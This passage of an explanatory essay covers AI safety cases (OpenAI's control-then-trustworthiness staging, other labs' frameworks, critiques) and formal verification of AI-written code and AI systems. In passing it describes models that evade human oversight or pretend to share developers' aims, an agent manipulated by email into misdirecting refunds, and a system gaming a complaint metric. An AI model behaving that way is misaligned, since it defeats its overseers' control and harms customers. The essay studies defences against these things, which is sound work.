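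OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can review the decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

The argument for safety changes as the model moves through these stages. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on control because, as 日本時事新聞 reports, the company doesn't think developers can yet prevent harm through training alone. When staff use the model, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so the argument depends less on isolation and more on whether the model is trustworthy.

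OpenAI describes the start of staff use as a major change in risk, but the published report and the outside tests come mainly at the next stage. A model could therefore work on the company's own systems for weeks before anyone outside has examined the argument for allowing it. Auditors with continuing access could prevent this by reviewing the case before staff start using the model.

### Other developers and the law

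Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compares the versions in force that year. Anthropic committed to making an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. At Google DeepMind, a model that reached an alert threshold triggered a response plan, which internal safety and compliance councils had to approve.

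An affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a threshold has no effect until tests show that the model has reached it. Both companies kept the final decision in-house, as OpenAI does.

Competing companies may be reluctant to hold back alone. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and what evidence would be enough to pass it. Until someone settles both, two companies could claim to follow the same rule while demanding very different evidence.

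OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies can use the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

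Under this framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that justification fail. These are two of the most useful parts of a safety case. An assessor could compare the stated conditions with later events and tell when the company needs to reconsider. But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making what it calls a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. An outsider can't easily check this unless the company also explains how each piece of evidence affected the decision.

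The framework's risk process applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones that might get around human oversight. The September guidelines extend to the training run, but they are OpenAI's own policy, and the company can change them.

Britain has taken a voluntary approach. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI warns that capabilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later become formal technical standards, but it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

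AISI could not impose safety cases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on the companies' goodwill. This arrangement has given its researchers early access to many models, but a company can refuse access to the model that most needs checking. An aircraft maker that refuses to show its evidence doesn't get its aircraft approved.

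### Should the case start earlier?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York criticize how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. They object that frontier safety cases mostly try to justify a finished model. They think a case should begin when development begins, influence the design and continue until the system leaves service.

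Engineers test how an aircraft engine copes with a bird strike, but the test is only one step in the argument that the engine is safe. The engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. A frontier developer, by contrast, may claim that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it at the end of development.

Decisions made before training could make a model safer. A developer might change the training data so that the model learns less about biological weapons, or reject a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. If the safety case starts only after training, the developer may have chosen the data and design without considering safety, and correcting those choices would mean repeating very expensive work.

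Feakins and colleagues add that the proposals justify safety cases by their record in other industries. AI developers can't appeal to that record if they leave out the methods those industries use, such as systematic hazard analysis.

One reply is that the idea of a safety case has always covered training as well as finished models. In August 2024, AISI defined a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context". Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment but said that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. OpenAI's later guidelines require a safety argument before the training run, and a pause if the argument fails.

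A stronger reply is that engine designers know much more than model developers do about the effects of their choices. They can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to an impact, but nobody can calculate how removing some documents from the training data will change a model's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished system than one for an engine does.

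That explains why developers need late tests, but they still need to record and justify their earlier choices. The criticism is largely right about the first proposals and only partly out of date. OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, which usually follows a long first phase of training on text and other data. By then, the developer has chosen the model's design and most of its training data. A safety case that began with those choices would be closer to the practice that Feakins and colleagues recommend.

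### Could a case give approval to dangerous work?

Some people in the industry want to slow frontier development, including 394 OpenAI employees who have signed a petition to "pace" it. One way to do this would be to require companies to make a convincing safety case before deploying a model, and to halt development if outside auditors reject it. Westover (2026) argues against this plan in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the website of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

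His first objection is that a company can create danger without releasing a model, because a thief could steal its methods and build a harmful one. Waiting until a model looks dangerous may also leave too little time to stop. And other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now shows them that the company is serious.

Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on disputed judgements, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, which would mislead people into thinking those models were safe. The Nimrod safety case posed the same danger, but with a much more familiar technology.

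A weak review might achieve little. Suppose 10 models in every 100 are dangerous, and reviewers reject two of those 10 but none of the safe ones. Of the 98 models they approve, 8 are dangerous, so the proportion falls only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. If people also dropped other precautions because a model had been approved, the review could do more harm than good.

The first objection is weaker against a rule that covers training and security as well as deployment. OpenAI's guidelines already cover training, and a company could add a claim about theft to the same safety case. The rule still depends on someone recognising the danger in time, so it doesn't fully answer Westover's point about the cliff.

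As for the second, if nobody can make a compelling case for a dangerous model, a strict reviewer would reject every such case. The rule would then stop development, which is what many critics of the industry want. Westover also lists the risk that the rule would pause development for too long. The outcome depends on who reviews the case and what they do when unsure. His prediction is most plausible when the reviewers work for the developer, and less plausible when they are independent and must be convinced before they approve a model.

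OpenAI makes a more modest claim for its documents, calling the safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepting that the complexity of each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This fairly answers the charge that the company thinks it can already prove its models safe. But an aim the company hasn't reached can't justify a decision today, so each document should state how far it falls short of a full safety case, and the leaders who approve a run despite the gap should record why.

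As a temporary measure, Westover would prefer limits that need less judgement, such as barring companies from using a model for AI research until six months after they make it, or capping the computing power they spend on such research. An inspector could check these limits more easily than a long argument. However, they would delay harmless work as much as dangerous work, and they provide no way to judge when it would be safe to lift them. Westover wants researchers to develop a better science of risk assessment in the meantime. Writing safety cases and having outsiders look for flaws in them would be a good way to do that, as long as nobody treated the early attempts as permission to proceed.

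### Does the method need a theory of agents?

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, doubts that engineers can apply safety cases to advanced AI without first solving some scientific problems. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what it means for something to have goals, make choices and be separate from its surroundings.

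The difficulty begins with the first step of a safety case, drawing a boundary around the system. If engineers draw it too tightly, they overlook risks that are their responsibility, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. The boundary of a collision-avoidance unit is the box and its connections. An AI agent, however, might write a program, store notes for later or ask another agent for help. It isn't obvious whether the program, the notes or the other agent are part of the system, and the answer can change while the agent works.

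The next step is to state the operational design domain. A general-purpose model has no list of permitted operating ranges like an aircraft's, and its own actions can create conditions that its designers never considered. Engineers usually assess a system in its intended use, but frontier developers must also consider people who deliberately misuse a model and, possibly, a model that works against its developers.

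Feakins and colleagues come from the same research community as Long but disagree with him on how easily its methods transfer. They think the basic methods don't depend on any particular technology, and apply them to two hazards of frontier models: help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. If Long is right, such an exercise can help organise the questions but can't settle some of the most important ones.

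The best reply to Long is that developers can often choose a boundary that doesn't depend on a theory of agents. The refund agent's designers, for example, can treat the model, its notes and every program it writes as one untrusted part, and draw the boundary at the payment system. They can then argue that ordinary code rejects any refund to the wrong account, however the agent arrived at the request. The operating conditions for that code are a short list of payment requests.

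This works for a control argument about a narrow harm, but not for a claim that a model will remain trustworthy when it has wide access and the situation is new, because that claim is about what the model will try to do. Developers have behavioural tests that bear on this, but no accepted account of what a model's goals are or when they stay the same. Long's criticism is therefore strongest against trustworthiness arguments, which OpenAI relies on more heavily once it gives a model to its own staff.

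## Using formal proof with large general-purpose models

A proof that a general-purpose model will never act dangerously would strengthen a safety case more than any number of tests. Nobody can yet prove this about a large language model. Engineers can, however, prove properties of the code a model writes and of simple systems built around it. For the refund agent, the corresponding claims might be:

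- about the model: no email can make it request a refund to a stranger
- about code it has written: the program that checks refunds rejects every such request
- about the whole system: no customer's money ends up with a stranger

The last claim also depends on the bank, the customer records and the staff who can change them.

### Proofs about the language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and calculates a score for every possible next token. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can run a model but not analyse its weights may have to try every input in the worst case. A verifier that does analyse the weights can cover many inputs at once, but only if they lie within a small region.

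*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses such regions to check whether replacing words with similar ones can change a model's output in tests of fairness and toxicity. It represents each region as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Like the linear bounds described earlier, a zonotope keeps track of inputs that several units share. The multiplications and curved functions in a language model add approximation errors in every layer, so the region grows.

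*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The vision transformers in the competition run by Ladner and colleagues have fewer than 80,000. Each token enters GPT-2 as a list of 768 numbers, and the method tries to certify that the model's top-scoring next token stays the same when these numbers change by up to 0.002. It succeeded on 20 of 50 samples and took about 18 seconds for each on one processor core. BERT-tiny, a sentence classifier with 4.4 million parameters, took 0.7 seconds.

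These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method estimates part of the bound by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the false certificates found in testing, but reduced the share of certified samples from 54 to 40 per cent. The tests covered 150 different samples from the two models, so even if these were independent, the error rate could still be as high as 2 per cent by the rule of three.

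The certified property is also very narrow. Replacing one word with another normally changes the numbers that represent the word by much more than 0.002, so the certified region probably contains no other sentence. The certificate covers only one token of an answer, which may contain hundreds.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use larger regions that contain each word's synonyms. Verifiers can't yet follow such a region through an entire language model, so Ladner and Althoff analyse one layer at a time, in models of up to about two billion parameters. They hope to combine these results by proving that every output of one block lies inside the region assumed for the next. At one layer of GPT-2, the region they can handle is still about five times too small.

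Researchers interpret a model using simplified networks that represent its layers. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far such a network can differ from the layer it represents. An auditor might block a request because the simplified network shows features related to cultivating a pathogen. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed these features to ones about workplace culture, and the auditor would have let the request through. Retraining reduced one of the limits by about 90 per cent, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive a change of synonyms.

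A faster verifier can't prove that paraphrasing a prompt leaves a model's next token unchanged if that is false. GPT-2 chose a different next token for 21 per cent of the paraphrases that changed a single word. Many of these differences in output are harmless, since the new answer may have the same meaning. A safety property would have to concern the meaning of the answer, and nobody has defined harmless answers precisely enough for a verifier to use.

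Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. Customers could use them to check that a supplier hasn't secretly substituted a cheaper model. In an assurance case, such a proof would, like a checksum, tie the evidence to the version in use. It wouldn't show that the response was correct or safe.

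### Code that comes with a proof

Proving a property of a program written by a model is much easier than proving a property of the model itself. In verified code generation, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains, a model must produce a program, a specification and a proof that the program satisfies the specification. A separate checker then accepts or rejects the proof. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because a sound checker rejects any faulty proof.

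The main tools differ in how much of the proof the author writes. In Lean, the author supplies a proof that a small program called the kernel checks step by step. In Dafny and Verus, the author adds hints to the code and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. This often takes less writing, but users have to trust the solver and the software that translates the program for it.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a program that reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly takes the last digit of the number and adds it to the end of the result. For 123, the remaining number and the result go through these states:

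(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)

The proof uses a loop invariant, which is a statement that stays true on every pass. Here, it is that appending the remaining digits to the result in reverse order gives the right final answer. This is true at the start, so it is still true when no digits remain, and the result is then the answer. The argument covers all 4.3 billion possible inputs without running the program on any of them. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in about two minutes.

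Several benchmarks measure how often models succeed at such tasks. The DafnyBench figures come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The last row comes from *AxDafny* (2026), which tested a system on competitive programming problems.

| Benchmark | Task | Model and conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Add missing hints to a program | Best result in the original study | 68% |
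| DafnyBench | The same | Best single model in a later test | 89% |
| VeriContest | Write code from a description | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 92% |
| VeriContest | Write a specification from a description | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 48% |
| VeriContest | Write a Verus proof for given code and specification | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 14% |
| VeriContest | Write all three from a description | GPT-5.5, one attempt | 5% |
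| VeriContest | Write a Lean proof for given code and specification | Claude Opus 5.5, up to 40 submissions | 100% |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny, medium difficulty | Produce a verified program | AxDafny | 52% |

The rise from 14 to 100 per cent on VeriContest exaggerates the difference between the models, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt, whereas Opus 5.5 had up to three hours per theorem and could test any number of drafts in Lean. But Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when Serbanuta and colleagues used the original Verus format. Its Lean proofs took a median of 3.4 minutes and cost a median of $1.20. All 1,325 cost $1,792, and a second run that tried a cheaper model first cost about $640.

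Most of these benchmarks use short exercises. *P³* (2026) introduces one based on real GitHub libraries, which should better reflect everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has already proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The team derived specifications from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to try to make it fail.

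According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Nobody could read that many lines, but a sound checker makes reading them unnecessary. Reviewers still need to read the statement of what Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a modelled computing environment, the programs exit normally without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. A program could satisfy this statement even if it always returned the wrong answer.

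Proving properties of compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. The proof still depends on an accurate model of the processor, and x86 is harder to model than simpler designs such as RISC-V, which Anthropic used.

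AI systems now also write machine-checked proofs of major open conjectures. Mathematicians had usually agreed on the statement of such a conjecture long before anyone proved it, but for most software, someone still has to decide what to prove about it.

### When the proof succeeds and the program is wrong

A programmer might specify a sorting function by requiring its output to be in ascending order. This Dafny program meets that specification:

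```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` requires every item in the output to be no larger than any later one. The program always returns an empty list, which has no items in the wrong order, so the proof succeeds. The specification also needs a line requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times:

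```
ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With this line added, Dafny rejects the program.

Omissions are harder to notice in business rules. Suppose the refund code must never pay back more than the customer paid, but the specification applies this limit to each request separately. The agent could then refund a £100 order twice, and the proof would still be correct. The specification has to limit the total refunded for each order.

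Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how misleading a verification score can be. They reproduced an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those had no `ensures` line. Without that line, Dafny checked matters such as whether a program would finish, but not whether it solved the problem.

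Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any program whose `ensures` lines don't refer to a definition in a separate specification. Between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, although faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some failures.

A proof covers only the properties in its specification. *AxDafny* verified programs for 52 of the 100 medium-difficulty problems, but only 6 of these programs passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory, and none failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications did not limit time or memory, and translating the programs into Python may have slowed them down.

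*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) studies the small programs that do calculations on graphics processors, including the arithmetic inside neural networks. One model's programs matched the reference calculation on all 30 problems, and another's on 18. For both models, the proofs of memory safety succeeded on the same 23 problems. Comparing results with the reference calculation would therefore not have revealed that seven of the first model's programs lacked a proof of memory safety.

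Teams can test a specification before anyone writes a proof. Serbanuta and colleagues tested whether translated specifications accepted known correct outputs and rejected deliberately altered ones. For the sorting function, an empty output for the input [3, 1, 2] would have exposed the missing line. This method validated 658 of 1,007 specifications. An AI agent reviewed the rest, though only a sample in some groups, and found no errors, but its review is weaker evidence than the tests.

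If only one answer should be acceptable for each input, the team can also use a prover to show that any two outputs meeting the specification are equal. The full sorting specification passes this test, but the weak one fails because it accepts both [] and [1] for the same input, since both are in order.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using proof to limit what an AI system does to the world as well as what it outputs. Their approach has three components:

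- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- **Safety specification:** a precise definition of the acceptable effects
- **Verifier:** a program that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

The earlier rule for switching a car to its fallback brakes is a small example. Its world model includes the assumption that the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and its specification is that the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle. At 20 metres per second, the car had to switch 36 metres away. On an icy road, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, and it would need about 104 metres. A car that switched at 36 metres would then hit the obstacle, even though the proof would still be valid.

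Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through causal models that experts have checked, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people want in every situation. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with automated red-teaming at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the range of possibilities it has covered.

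The proposal includes fairly modest applications, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would cover the machine's control software. The proof wouldn't rule out the machine making a dangerous sequence missing from the list, or someone joining harmless-looking pieces made on two machines. The medical example is much more ambitious, because it needs a model of the human body. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach.

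### Proving the parts around the model

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda, recommends a more selective use of proof for physical systems, such as cars and drones, that contain large general-purpose models. It advises engineers to verify the parts of the system whose correct behaviour they can state precisely, and to make explicit what those parts assume about the model, rather than try to prove the whole model correct.

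Engineers can use contracts to prove properties of a system that contains a learned model. Suppose a vision model estimates the positions of pedestrians, and a conventional planner chooses the car's path. The vision model's contract might guarantee positions within half a metre of the truth in daylight with a clean lens. Engineers then prove that the planner avoids every pedestrian if the positions are that accurate. At night, the vision component must signal that the guarantee doesn't apply, and a runtime monitor transfers control to a safe fallback.

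The planner's guarantee can be proved, but the vision model's guarantee about positions rests on tests and has an error rate. If the vision model misses a pedestrian in daylight, the vehicle can still hit that person even though the planner meets its contract. The proof is still useful because it rules out one possible cause of failure and gives testers an exact requirement for the vision model.

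Under this agenda, AI also helps write specifications, but its output is treated as a draft. TARGET translates traffic regulations into a small formal language, checks that the result follows that language's rules, and uses it to generate driving tests. Another system, SAFE, reconstructs crashes from accident reports. TARGET's check can catch a badly formed rule but not a well-formed one that misstates the law, so a person should compare each rule with the original regulation.

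### What cheaper proof changes

The cost of proof used to be a major objection to these plans. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software required a great deal of highly specialised work. Proofs for short programs now cost about a dollar each, so the objection is much weaker for ordinary code whose specification already exists. Teams can also afford to repeat proofs after every change, which makes proof practical for frequently updated software. Proofs about the language models themselves have not become similarly cheap.

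Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the benchmark results support it. They also warn that a proof about an AI-written formal model of a program may not apply to the program itself. Serbanuta and colleagues addressed this risk by running translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched the original program's.

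**Harm is hard to specify.** Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work until a system optimises for it. For instance, if the specification limits the number of complaints, a system could satisfy it by making complaints harder to file.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification can be stricter than necessary, and that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though they can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. AI systems can also propose specifications and find cases where two of them disagree. Making proofs easier to produce also makes this comparison easier, which weakens the objection for bounded tasks like refunds. But proof can't determine which of two specifications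 better captures what people mean by harm.

**The world is too complex to model.** The proposed answer is to include uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 1,000 and n at 1,000, this is only 37 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent, ε must be about 1 in 20,000, and making proofs easier to produce does not reduce it. By the rule of three, showing through testing that ε is this low would take nearly 60,000 independent steps without an error in the model. The tests would also have to resemble the situations that the AI system creates, which is difficult if the system finds plans that nobody anticipated.

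Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour by listing a range of possible actions, instead of predicting one, and proving the system safe for all of them. This avoids relying on a doubtful prediction, but a wide range can make the system useless. For example, if the range includes any pedestrian jumping into the road at any moment, a car on a busy street may be provably safe only if it stays parked.

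They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing. To carry out a plan, a system needs to predict only that plan's consequences, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. People may also be unable to check the system's predictions because of the form they take. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect those assumptions.

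**Physical systems can break the assumptions of a proof.** Attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly accessing one row can change bits in a neighbouring row, an effect that a model of the software would not include. Proofs about compiled code remove some assumptions, and proofs about the chip's design could remove more. Sensors and tamper-resistant hardware can detect some of the remaining failures. Engineers still have to confirm by measurement that a real chip, brake or lens behaves as its model assumes.

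Even a perfect model of physics would leave some safety questions open. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone. Researchers need experiments to learn those facts, however easily an AI system can write the proof that follows.
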